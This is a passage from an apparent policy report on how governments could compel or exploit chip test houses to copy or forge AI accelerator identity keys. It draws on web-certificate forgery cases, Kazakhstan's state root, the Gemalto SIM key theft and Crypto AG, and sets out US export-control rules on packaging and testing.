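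Apple could respond to the notice by withdrawing a feature, a change its customers could see. A test house under a similar order might also be able to stop accepting sealed-key work, which would at least make the designer ask why. It would not have that option if the order required it to keep provisioning as usual and add a few false enrolments.

### What the safeguards can do in time

The laws differ a good deal in how well they fit the two things that officials might want from a test plant.

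| Law | Does it cover a test plant? | Copying device keys | Enrolling false keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act (US) | Yes, if a court has a case to support | Possible, but a warrant or subpoena is simpler | Unsettled |
| Section 702 (US, lapsed but partly in force) | Apparently, by its wording | Arguable, to collect a foreigner's communications | Arguable for the same purpose |
| Defense Production Act Title I (US) | Yes | No obvious basis | Very weak basis |
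| Assistance and Access Act (Australia) | Plausibly, if its chips are likely to be used in Australia | Possible for a particular target | Probably barred as a false statement |
| Investigatory Powers Act notice (Britain) | Possibly, through its own network | Arguable, to support a warrant | Arguable, but a poor fit |
| Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, Part III (Britain) | Yes | Exempt if the keys only sign | No |

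A company in any of these countries can take its objections to a court or tribunal, whereas the manager in Suzhou has no clear way to do so. Some of the limits on these powers are also specific enough for a lawyer to use, such as Australia's exclusion of false statements and Britain's exemption for signature keys. China's general duties to assist have no comparable limits.

When an order arrives, however, the designer may know no more about it than if it had been served in Suzhou. Section 702 directives are secret. The recipient of a British notice may not reveal its existence without permission, and Australia's penalties for disclosure are severe. Sealed court orders can silence an American company in an ordinary criminal case, as they silenced Levison. According to Carmichael and colleagues, two members of Congress told the British tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American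 vice-president and attorney-general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

The Apple dispute also shows how slowly the courts can work. Officials leaked news of the notice within weeks, but about 93 weeks passed between the first report in February 2025 and the tribunal's confirmation. A plant finishing 10,000 chips a week would have provisioned about 930,000 in that time. A designer that learned of an order only then could revoke the affected identities, but it could not recover data already sent to a false accelerator or repeat inspections that clones had answered. Courts protect a designer much better if a plant can challenge an order before it has to comply. Australia's consultation period usually allows this for new capabilities, and an American company can ask a judge to stay an order, though the judge may refuse.

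These limits also apply only when the government compels help. An American test house could agree to help for money, patriotism or the prospect of future contracts, and a classified contract would then require it to keep quiet. A designer that chooses a plant in Arizona for the protection of American courts is assuming that the plant would go to court rather than cooperate.

### China's questions about the H20

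The safeguards are less persuasive to foreign buyers. Section 702 was written for collecting foreigners' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that even the warrant rule reformers want Congress to add would cover only searches for Americans' messages. That rule would give little protection to a Chinese company using American accelerators.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. NVIDIA had designed the H20, an accelerator, to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips, and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would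 let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches or spyware either.

China's regulator published no technical evidence, and no public evidence shows that the H20 had a backdoor. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wanted companies to buy more domestic chips. But the regulator's reasoning was much like the American telecoms regulator's case against Huawei, which relied partly on what Chinese law could make a company do. Neither NVIDIA's denial nor a test house's compliance statements could fully dispel that kind of suspicion.

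The lawmakers' calls led to the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported advanced chips have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The check could rely on software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict the audits could move smuggled chips before the auditors arrive.

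The bill's toughest option would make chips respond to signals that help establish their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives privately told him during technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

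By early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills tightening chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

A location check would not itself be a backdoor or require anyone to forge an identity. It would give the United States more reason to keep chip identities authentic, since a smuggler with a cloned key could answer the check from the approved site while the real chip ran elsewhere. But a buyer in Shanghai would find it hard to confirm that the new firmware only helped locate the chip. Audits would need no change to the chip, so the amount of new firmware the buyer had to trust would depend on the method the Commerce Department chose.

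## States that forged web certificates or obtained device keys

Laws show only what a state could order. There is no documented case of a state forging an AI chip's identity, so the best evidence of what states do in practice comes from websites, SIM cards and cipher machines. A website proves its identity much as an AI chip does. It holds a secret key, and a company called a certificate authority signs a statement that the matching public key belongs to the site.

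In *Certified Lies* (2010), the American researchers Soghoian and Stamm described how a government could exploit this system through what they called a compelled certificate creation attack. The government orders a certificate authority on its own territory to sign a false website certificate, then uses it to read people's encrypted traffic. In their fictional example, an American executive on a business trip to France logs in to her company's webmail from a hotel. French agents read what she sends and leak it to the company she is negotiating with.

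### How the compelled-certificate attack works

In the hotel, the attack would go like this:

1. The agency generates a key pair and orders a French certificate authority to certify that the public key belongs to the webmail site. The authority only has to skip its usual identity check.
2. The agency puts a small device on the hotel's network, between the executive's laptop and the internet.
3. When her browser asks for the webmail site, the device answers in the site's place and presents the false certificate.
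4. The browser checks that the certificate names the right site and is still valid, that the device holds the matching secret key, and that the signature leads back to an authority on the browser's list. All these checks succeed, so the browser shows its lock icon.
5. The device opens its own connection to the real site and passes the traffic back and forth, reading all of it.

The attack works because browsers accept a certificate for any site from any authority on their list. When Soghoian and Stamm wrote, Microsoft trusted 264 root authorities, Apple 166 and Firefox 144. Each root could give intermediate authorities the same power to certify any site. The agency could therefore demand an intermediate certificate, which would let it sign as many false certificates as it liked without going back to the authority.

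AI chips are better protected in this respect. A verifier accepts only certificates that lead back to the chip's designer, so it would reject one signed by an unrelated company in another country. A government has to compel the designer or a site that signs on the designer's behalf.

Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had used the attack, but they found a product that seemed designed for it. Packet Forensics, an Arizona company, marketed an interception device of about four square inches to intelligence and police agencies. Its brochure said that users could import a copy of a legitimate key, "potentially by court order", or generate look-alike keys. A spokesman first denied to Wired News that the device worked as advertised, then said the next day that there was nothing special about the technology. This is good evidence that the company expected demand from governments,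 but it doesn't show that anyone compelled a certificate authority.

The researchers doubted that such an order would be lawful in the United States. It would interfere with the authority's business of verifying identities. It would also force the authority to lie, and the authority could object to that on free-speech grounds, as an Arizona test plant could.

They also thought that governments with their own certificate authorities would avoid using them for spying, because anyone who found a false certificate could trace its signature to the government. Forged chip identities are harder to trace to the state responsible, because a false enrolment carries the designer's signature and a clone presents the real certificate of a real chip.

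Soghoian and Stamm proposed a defence called Certlock, a Firefox add-on that records which country a site's certificate authority is in and warns the user if a new certificate comes from an authority in a different country. Certlock would detect Finland using a Finnish authority to impersonate Google's mail service, which had a certificate from an American authority. It would not detect the United States using an American authority to impersonate a Chinese bank that had bought its real certificate from the same company.

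They therefore advised websites to choose a certificate authority in the country where they store their users' data, because an authority elsewhere exposes the users to a second government. By the same reasoning, an American chip designer should provision its chips in the United States, so that fewer governments can forge the chips' identities.

### The French and Chinese certificates

Late on 3 December 2013, Google learned of unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) traced them to an intermediate authority under ANSSI, the French government's cyber security agency, which ran a root that browsers trusted. According to Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013), an authority subordinate to ANSSI had put an intermediate certificate on a network monitoring device. The device then generated certificates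 for websites its owner did not control.

The subordinate authority belonged to the French treasury. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, ANSSI blamed "human error" during work to improve security at the finance ministry. ANSSI told Google that the device was on a private network whose users knew about the inspection. Mozilla also believed that the interception had stayed within that network.

"Human error" is only a partial explanation. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015), which compares several such cases, says that the French body had decided to intercept traffic to block unsafe websites and had issued itself a certificate to do so. Many employers inspect traffic this way, but they normally install a private root certificate on their own computers, whereas the treasury used a certificate that browsers worldwide accepted. The state did not have to compel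 a certificate authority because it already owned one. The same certificate would have worked on a hotel network in Paris, so outsiders were safe only because of where the treasury had installed the interception device.

Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, reported that in March 2015 Google had found more unauthorised certificates for its domains, this time from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. MCS had received an intermediate certificate from CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center. CNNIC answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that later questioned NVIDIA about the H20.

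According to Mozilla, CNNIC gave MCS a test certificate valid for 23 days. A contract limited MCS to using it for its own domains, but nothing in the certificate enforced this. MCS stored the secret key in what it thought was its most secure machine, a firewall that could also intercept encrypted traffic. When people on MCS's network browsed the web, the firewall automatically issued certificates for the sites they visited.

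In *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks*, GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, called Google's discovery "concrete proof" that CNNIC was complicit in interception attacks on users in China. In its *Clarification on some media’s claim* (2015), CNNIC denied issuing any certificate for such attacks and said that MCS had used the certificate only for internal tests. Langley wrote that CNNIC's explanation fitted the facts. Google and CNNIC investigated together, and neither believed that anyone had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network.

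Negligence is the more likely explanation, because a government that wanted to spy secretly would have little reason to give an unrestricted certificate to an Egyptian business partner. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) also mentions a 2013 interception attack in China on the software site GitHub. That attack used an untrusted certificate, which triggered browser warnings. CNNIC could have supplied a trusted one. This does not rule out that CNNIC helped the state, but GreatFire's evidence does not show that it did.

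CNNIC was still seriously negligent. It broke its own published rules, and in May 2014 it had told Mozilla that it operated all its subordinate authorities itself. Mozilla thought an audit might well have missed the MCS certificate, because audit rules required sampling only one certificate or 3 percent of those issued each quarter.

Sampling would work better against bulk forgery at a chip plant. If 500 of 100,000 device certificates were false, a random 3 percent sample would contain about 15 of them. But the auditor would have to recognise them as false, which would probably mean finding the physical chips after the plant had shipped them.

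A certificate authority may also sell this power voluntarily. According to Mozilla, Trustwave, a commercial authority, knowingly issued two intermediate certificates to a company that wanted to intercept traffic on its own network. When this came out in 2012, Mozilla blocked both certificates but took no specific action against Trustwave.

### State roots in Kazakhstan and Russia

Kazakhstan openly tried to intercept web traffic. In November 2015 it amended its communications law to make internet providers use a "national security certificate" for encrypted traffic to and from other countries. According to an announcement that Walton copied to a web-standards mailing list, users would have to install the certificate themselves. Their browsers would then accept any website certificate signed by the state.

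The government dropped the plan after several organisations sued, according to Sundara Raman and colleagues. It also asked Mozilla to add its root certificate to Firefox's list, which would have made it work without any action by users. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and because it feared the government would use the root for interception.

Kazakhstan tried again on 17 July 2019. Providers told customers by text message to install the certificate on all their devices or risk problems reaching some websites. Nobody had to install it, but most of the affected sites would not open without it, even if the user clicked through the warnings.

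Sundara Raman and colleagues measured the interception by connecting to 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan and requesting popular websites by name. They saw false certificates on connections to 7 percent of the servers from North America and 24 percent from a machine inside the country. All the intercepted connections passed through Kazakhtelecom, the largest provider. Of the 10,000 most popular domains, 37 triggered interception, including 20 Google services and seven connected with Facebook. These domains look much more like surveillance targets than sites chosen to protect users from fraud and hacking, which the government said was the system's purpose.

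The interception stopped on 7 August, after 21 days of intermittent use. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, officials called the interception a successful pilot and said they might use it again. Two weeks later, Firefox and Chrome blocked the root, even for users who had installed it. In December 2020 Kazakh internet providers started telling customers to install a new root. MacRumors' *Apple and Other Browser Makers Ban Kazakhstan HTTPS Certificate Used to Surveil Citizens* (2020) reports that providers in the capital had to block foreign sites such as Google and Twitter for anyone without the new root. Erwin and Wilson announced in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (2020) that Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft would block this root too.

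Kazakhstan's law compelled internet providers, but the state did not secretly order a trusted authority to issue false certificates. It seems to have acted openly because no authority that browsers trusted would sign for it. A state that hosts a chip designer's signing machine would not need to ask users to install anything, because verifiers already accept what the machine signs.

In 2026 Western sanctions started to push Russians towards a state root. ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) reported in June that GlobalSign, a certificate authority registered in Belgium and owned by a Japanese group, had begun revoking the certificates of Russian companies under EU sanctions. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* covered the revocations in August. In November the Russian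 newspaper Kommersant reported a domain registrar's warning that dozens more organisations on EU and American sanctions lists could lose their certificates.

Russia's digital ministry responded by asking people to install Russian certificates, which have existed since 2022, according to the newspaper Vechernyaya Kazan. No public evidence shows that Russia has used them for interception, but anyone who installs a state root certificate gives the state the technical ability to intercept their encrypted web traffic, as Kazakhstan wanted to do.

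The revocations also show that an authority's location can matter even if nobody forges anything. A government could similarly order a chip designer to revoke the identities of genuine accelerators in a sanctioned country. The chips might keep computing, but a foreign customer could no longer verify them by attestation.

### SIM keys and Gemalto

British and American intelligence agencies reportedly obtained large numbers of device keys without ordering any company to help. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that Britain's GCHQ and America's National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the network of Gemalto, a Dutch-registered company that made about two billion SIM cards a year.

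A SIM card holds a secret key *K*, and the phone network keeps a copy. To check a phone, the network sends a random number *r*, and both sides compute

(response, session key) = f(*K*, *r*)

The SIM sends back the response, and the session key encrypts the call. The number *r* is sent by radio unencrypted. An agency that has *K* and records the radio signal can therefore compute the session key and listen to the call, even months later. It could also clone the SIM.

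A phone network needs its own copy of each SIM card's key, so SIM makers had to send files of keys to phone companies. According to The Intercept, GCHQ searched the emails of people at SIM makers and phone companies to find these files, some of which were sent with weak encryption or none. By June 2010 it had reportedly collected about 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia. In an internal slide, GCHQ also claimed to have access to the entire network of Gemalto, a SIM maker.

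Gemalto replied six days after the article appeared. It said it had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011 and that a British and American operation had "probably happened". But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys, so they could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that it had largely moved to a secure system for sending keys by 2010, and that it had never sold SIM cards to the Somali phone company in the report.

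Both accounts could be largely true. The reported numbers mostly concern keys in transit between companies, which fits Gemalto's claim that the attackers did not reach its production systems. If Gemalto never supplied the Somali company, the 300,000 keys must have come from another manufacturer, which suggests the whole industry had the same weakness. But six days was little time to investigate intrusions that were four or five years old, and a skilled attacker might have left few traces. Gemalto also said stolen keys would expose only calls on old 2G networks. That is doubtful, because 3G and 4G phones also derive their session keys from the SIM's permanent key, though an eavesdropper may need a second secret from the phone company.

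The Gemalto theft resembles the loss of an injected-key file from a test house, except that a SIM key has to exist in two places, while an accelerator's device key does not because the verifier needs only the public half. A designer that uses sealed keys therefore has no file for a foreign agency to steal. If it injects keys, using a plant in a friendly country with strict courts offers little protection against such theft, since the foreign states in the Gemalto case, Britain and the United States, were both allies of the company's home state, the Netherlands.

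### The secret owners of Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. Their reporting drew on internal CIA and German intelligence histories. Germany sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

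The agencies arranged for Crypto AG to sell many governments machines with weakened encryption, so American and German codebreakers could read supposedly secure messages without needing to copy the customers' keys. Some friendly governments received stronger machines. According to the CIA history, the designers wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would not detect and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them. That is a reason not to treat "human error" as a complete answer from a state body, though it is not evidence that ANSSI was lying.

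Customers who chose Crypto AG because Switzerland was neutral did not know that foreign intelligence agencies secretly owned the company. Shell arrangements hid the owners, even from most employees. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known of the agencies' role since 1993. A chip designer that checks only a test house's location or its owner on paper could likewise miss which government controls it.

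Some of Crypto AG's engineers noticed that the encryption was weaker than it should have been, and managers overruled or dismissed those who tried to fix it. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although he apparently knew nothing about the owners. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines. The company denied it and stayed in business for another two decades.

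For AI chips, the closest equivalent is a sabotaged random number generator, which would leave certificates and production counts looking normal. Engineers studying the circuit would be the most likely to notice, as at Crypto AG, but they might work for the company hiding the sabotage.

### Browser distrust and public logs

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority by refusing to accept its certificates, but they had been reluctant to do so when Soghoian and Stamm wrote. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and made hundreds of false certificates, including one that an Iranian internet provider used to intercept connections to Google. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which soon went bankrupt. Microsoft delayed its update blocking DigiNotar certificates for a week in the Netherlands at the request of the Dutch government, which used them for its own services.

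The French and Chinese cases led to more limited penalties. Google and Mozilla restricted ANSSI's certificates to .fr and the domains of 12 French overseas territories, so their browsers would no longer accept a false ANSSI certificate for an American website. Google removed CNNIC's roots from its products but temporarily continued to accept existing CNNIC certificates that were on a public list.

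Mozilla rejected any CNNIC certificate dated 1 April 2015 or later. This cutoff relied on CNNIC to date its certificates honestly, so Mozilla also asked for a full list of valid ones and reserved the right to act if an unlisted certificate with an earlier date turned up. If a chip designer lost control of a plant, an off-site list of device certificates would help it detect backdated ones in the same way.

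Google had already developed a more general defence, called Certificate Transparency. An authority sends each new certificate to several logs that anyone can read. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate, normally within 24 hours. The authority attaches these receipts to the certificate, and browsers such as Chrome reject any public authority's certificate that lacks them. Website owners can check the logs for certificates they never ordered.

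To stop a log from quietly deleting or changing an entry, its operator arranges the fingerprints of all the certificates in a tree:

leaf = H(0 ‖ certificate)
parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here H is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. H combines each pair of fingerprints into a new one on the level above, until one remains at the top, which the log signs. Changing any certificate would change the top fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and the checker recomputes the top. For a log of about a billion certificates, this takes 30 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's.

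A state could also compel a log to show one tree to its victim and another to everyone else. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that many independent witnesses sign an authority's statements before anyone accepts them. If the witnesses were in different countries, a single government would struggle to compel enough of them. The paper also notes that monitoring detects misuse only afterward, which puts victims in a race with the attacker. Late detection is less of a problem for an arms inspector, who can correct a count, than for a company that has already sent its model weights to a fake accelerator.

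### How far the comparison with chips holds

Public logs work well for websites because a site's owner knows which certificates it ordered. Nobody has equally direct knowledge about chips. A log could show that a plant had enrolled 100,500 chips, but the designer would need an independent count to know that only 100,000 existed.

Logs also don't detect copied keys, because copying a key creates no new certificate. When the American government obtained Lavabit's private key, for example, there was no false certificate to log.

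| Forgery | Would a public log show it? | What would stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| False website certificate from a trusted authority | Yes, as a certificate the owner did not order | Revoking the certificate |
| Website certificate under a state root that users installed | No, because browsers don't require logging for such roots | Blocking the root |
| Copied website key | No | Revoking the certificate and making a new key |
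| False enrolment of a chip | Only if someone has an independent count | Revoking the false certificate |
| Cloned chip | No | Revoking the real chip's certificate as well |
| Weak keys in every chip of a model | No, though a log might reveal duplicates | Replacing the keys or the chips |

Repairing the damage is also much cheaper for a website, whose owner can generate a new key and get a new certificate within minutes, often for free. A phone company can mail a customer a new SIM card. An accelerator's device key, however, usually cannot be replaced. If an occupier of Taiwan captured a year's worth of injected keys, as in the earlier example, the 520,000 affected chips would have cost their buyers $15.6 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. The chips would still compute, but customers and inspectors could no longer rely on the keys to identify them.

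With sealed keys, the damage would be easier to repair. If only the certificates were in doubt, the designer could inspect the chips and issue new certificates for the same keys. Inspecting half a million accelerators in data centres around the world would still be slow, and some owners might refuse.

False website certificates also expire fairly soon. Since March 2026, industry rules have limited new website certificates to 200 days, and the limit is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. A device certificate normally has to last as long as the chip, so an undetected false enrolment could remain useful for years.

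AI chip designers also have different incentives from browser makers. Google and Mozilla could reject CNNIC because they did not sell its certificates, and Google's own websites were among those at risk. An AI chip designer decides whether to revoke its own products' certificates, and its customers would blame it for the disruption if it did. So it would have a commercial reason to demand strong proof of a forgery before acting, and a cloned key may leave very little evidence.

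## United States export rules that depend on where a chip is packaged and tested

American export law already treats identical chips differently depending on who packaged them and where. Since January 2025, foundries have had to assume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI accelerator if the United States has not vetted its designer. A trusted packaging company can rebut that assumption, but a company with a Chinese parent cannot. The Pentagon has its own list of trusted chip suppliers, and the European Commission wants to judge technology suppliers partly by their home country. All these rules use a company's location or ownership as a sign of reliability, but the checks they require are mostly unrelated to device keys.

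### The Sophgo orders

The foundry rule grew out of a case in which a customer misled a foundry. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) writes in a letter to the Commerce Department that TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. Sophgo ordered the chips as its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which had been under a strict American export ban since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found the TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend accelerators. According to the letter, TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty.

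A product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was already a warning sign for foundries, but the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decided that this was not enough. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, notes that a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that does its own packaging may have signed a contract that stops it from analysing the customer's design. BIS therefore chose the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package as criteria because they are easier to verify.

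### The presumption and how to rebut it

The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors. That includes many ordinary processors for phones, laptops and cars. A foundry or test house that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip is a data-centre chip in entry 3A090.a of the American control list. The presumption binds only foundries and test houses, not companies that handle the chip later.

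Entry 3A090.a depends on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The entry covers a chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if both its TPP is at least 1,600 and its TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. A chip that does 150 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of exactly 4,800.

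The January 2025 rule gave foundries and test houses three ways to rebut the presumption:

- **The designer vouches for the chip.** An approved or authorised designer can supply a datasheet showing that the chip is below the limits. BIS named 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA and AMD. Authorised designers are companies in Taiwan and certain other countries, without a Chinese parent, that agree to extra reporting. Since April 2026 they have also had to apply for approval, and their temporary status ends 180 days after they apply.
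- **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It can then attest that the transistor count is below the limit, but only if the packaging plant is outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.
- **An approved test house packages it.** The test house makes the same attestation. BIS approved 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Powertech, Samsung and TSMC. King Yuan, which does some of AMD's work, was not among them.

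BIS vetted the first 24 test houses using public sources and other information available to the government. Later applicants must describe their owners and any links to governments or armed forces, keep records, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Officials may review a plant before approving it but don't have to, so a listed plant may never have been inspected. A plant in mainland China would have particular trouble agreeing to such reviews because China's Decree 834 limits the gathering of supply-chain information.

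Companies based in China, or with an ultimate parent there, cannot apply. BIS says they are "at risk of facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. This concern is close to the worry about forged chip identities, because it assumes that a company's home country can affect whether its statements are true. It is a prediction about incentives, and BIS cites no case of a Chinese packager giving a false transistor count. In the Sophgo case, the designer lied, and the foundry was in Taiwan.

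### Counting transistors

In December 2026, a package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors to pass the test. On 1 January 2027, the limit rises to 35 billion for packages without high-bandwidth memory, so such a package with 32 billion transistors would pass after failing the day before. The limit rises again to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028, but BIS presumably meant the limit to stay at 35 billion that year.

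The packager can estimate the number of transistors on a die by multiplying the die's area by the number that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. For a die of 200 square millimetres and a process that fits 125 million per square millimetre, the estimate is 25 billion. This method usually overestimates, because real designs leave space. If it puts a die over the limit, as it would for a 260-square-millimetre die at 32.5 billion, the packager can use standard design software to estimate the number from the design file, and may find that the die is under the limit.

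The packager must add up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the package. Two dies with 25 billion transistors each total 50 billion, so neither a foundry nor a test house could truthfully attest that the package is below the limit. BIS wants confirmation from the company that assembles the final package because a foundry that ships bare dies doesn't know how many the customer will combine.

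### The rule's status in December 2026

For more than a year it was unclear how much of the foundry rule applied, because the rule depended on a worldwide licence requirement in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a "rule", so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. In August the House committee's chairman asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. He wrote that, as far as the committee knew, foundries including TSMC had followed it throughout.

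BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry presumption. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The worldwide licence requirement is gone, but exporters still need a licence to send controlled AI chips to China and several other groups of countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

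In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) explains that attestations from foundries and approved test houses no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the listed groups or the five added countries. Such a designer must now get approval itself. The aim of the change is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI chip into dies below the transistor limit, and ordering them from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan.

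### One die packaged at different plants

Suppose a small Taiwanese company designs a processor for car cameras. The processor has 25 billion transistors, no high-bandwidth memory and a TPP far below 1,600. The company has never applied for approval. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan in December 2026, and the packager ships the finished chips directly to a car-parts maker in Shenzhen.

| Who packages the die | Does the attestation count? | Treatment of the chip |
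|---|---|---|
| Approved company in Taiwan | Yes | Not presumed to be an AI chip, so it needs no licence as one |
| Unapproved company in Taiwan | No | Presumed to be an AI chip, so the shipment to Shenzhen needs a licence |
| Chinese-owned plant on the mainland | No, and the owner cannot apply for approval | TSMC needs a licence just to send the bare dies to the plant |
| Approved company's plant on the mainland | Apparently yes | Apparently not presumed to be an AI chip |

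The silicon and the transistor count are the same in every row. The unapproved Taiwanese company's report of that count has no legal effect, even though it might be as accurate as its approved competitor's.

BIS excluded mainland sites only in the rule for foundries that do their own packaging. The rule for approved test houses lists companies without restricting where their plants are. Amkor, for example, has a large plant in Shanghai. Samsung is both a foundry and an approved test house, and it has a packaging plant in Suzhou. It apparently could rely on packaging done there as an approved test house, though not as a foundry. BIS probably didn't intend this, and a careful exporter would ask BIS before relying on it. If the list is meant to avoid places where a government can put pressure on a packager, the omission is a serious gap, because Chinese law covers Amkor's Shanghai staff as fully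 as it covers the staff of a Chinese-owned plant.

Changing the designer can matter more than changing the packager. If AMD had designed the camera processor, its datasheet would rebut the presumption in every row. If the designer were in Singapore, even an attestation from the approved Taiwanese company would not rebut it.

AMD's Penang plant cannot become an approved test house because its majority owner, Tongfu, has its headquarters in China. This hardly matters for AMD's less powerful chips, because AMD can vouch for them itself, but a true AI accelerator is controlled whatever anyone attests. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS guidance in May 2026 kept the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, even outside China. An exception for chip manufacturing, as BIS worded it in January 2025, also excludes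 such companies. Sending controlled accelerators to Penang for final test therefore seems to need a licence. AMD or its foundry may have one, but the requirement makes it somewhat less likely that Penang handles AMD's most powerful accelerators.

### Testing H200s on American soil

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case for exports to China of accelerators with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 is well below both limits. It does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second.

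The exporter had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips. For each product, the total computing power it sent to China could be no more than half of what it sold in the United States. The buyer had to have procedures to prevent misuse, including by remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product before it went to China.

The laboratory had to confirm that the product's technical capabilities matched the exporter's claims. This guarded against a chip that was faster than its datasheet stated. Bringing the chips into the country also let the government charge a 25 percent tariff on them before they left.

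An H200 already has its device key when it reaches the laboratory. If a plant in Asia had copied the keys of 10,000 H200s during final test, all 10,000 would still run at the right speed and pass the laboratory's test. A laboratory could challenge each chip and record its identity, which would give the government a list of the chips that lawfully went to China. But the copied keys would produce the same valid answers as the originals, so the list would not reveal them.

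The detour gives Chinese buyers a different reason to worry, because testing in the United States puts the chips where American law applies shortly before delivery. China's internet regulator had already questioned NVIDIA about supposed backdoors in the H20, an accelerator that did not go through such an inspection. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tampered with chips during the American tests, but a certificate from an American laboratory does little to reassure a buyer who distrusts the American government.

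### The Pentagon's trusted suppliers

The Defense Department examines plants much more closely under its trusted-supplier programme. Its chip agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, accredits individual companies and sites for separate steps, including design, wafer manufacture, packaging and testing. The department generally requires accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for its sensitive systems.

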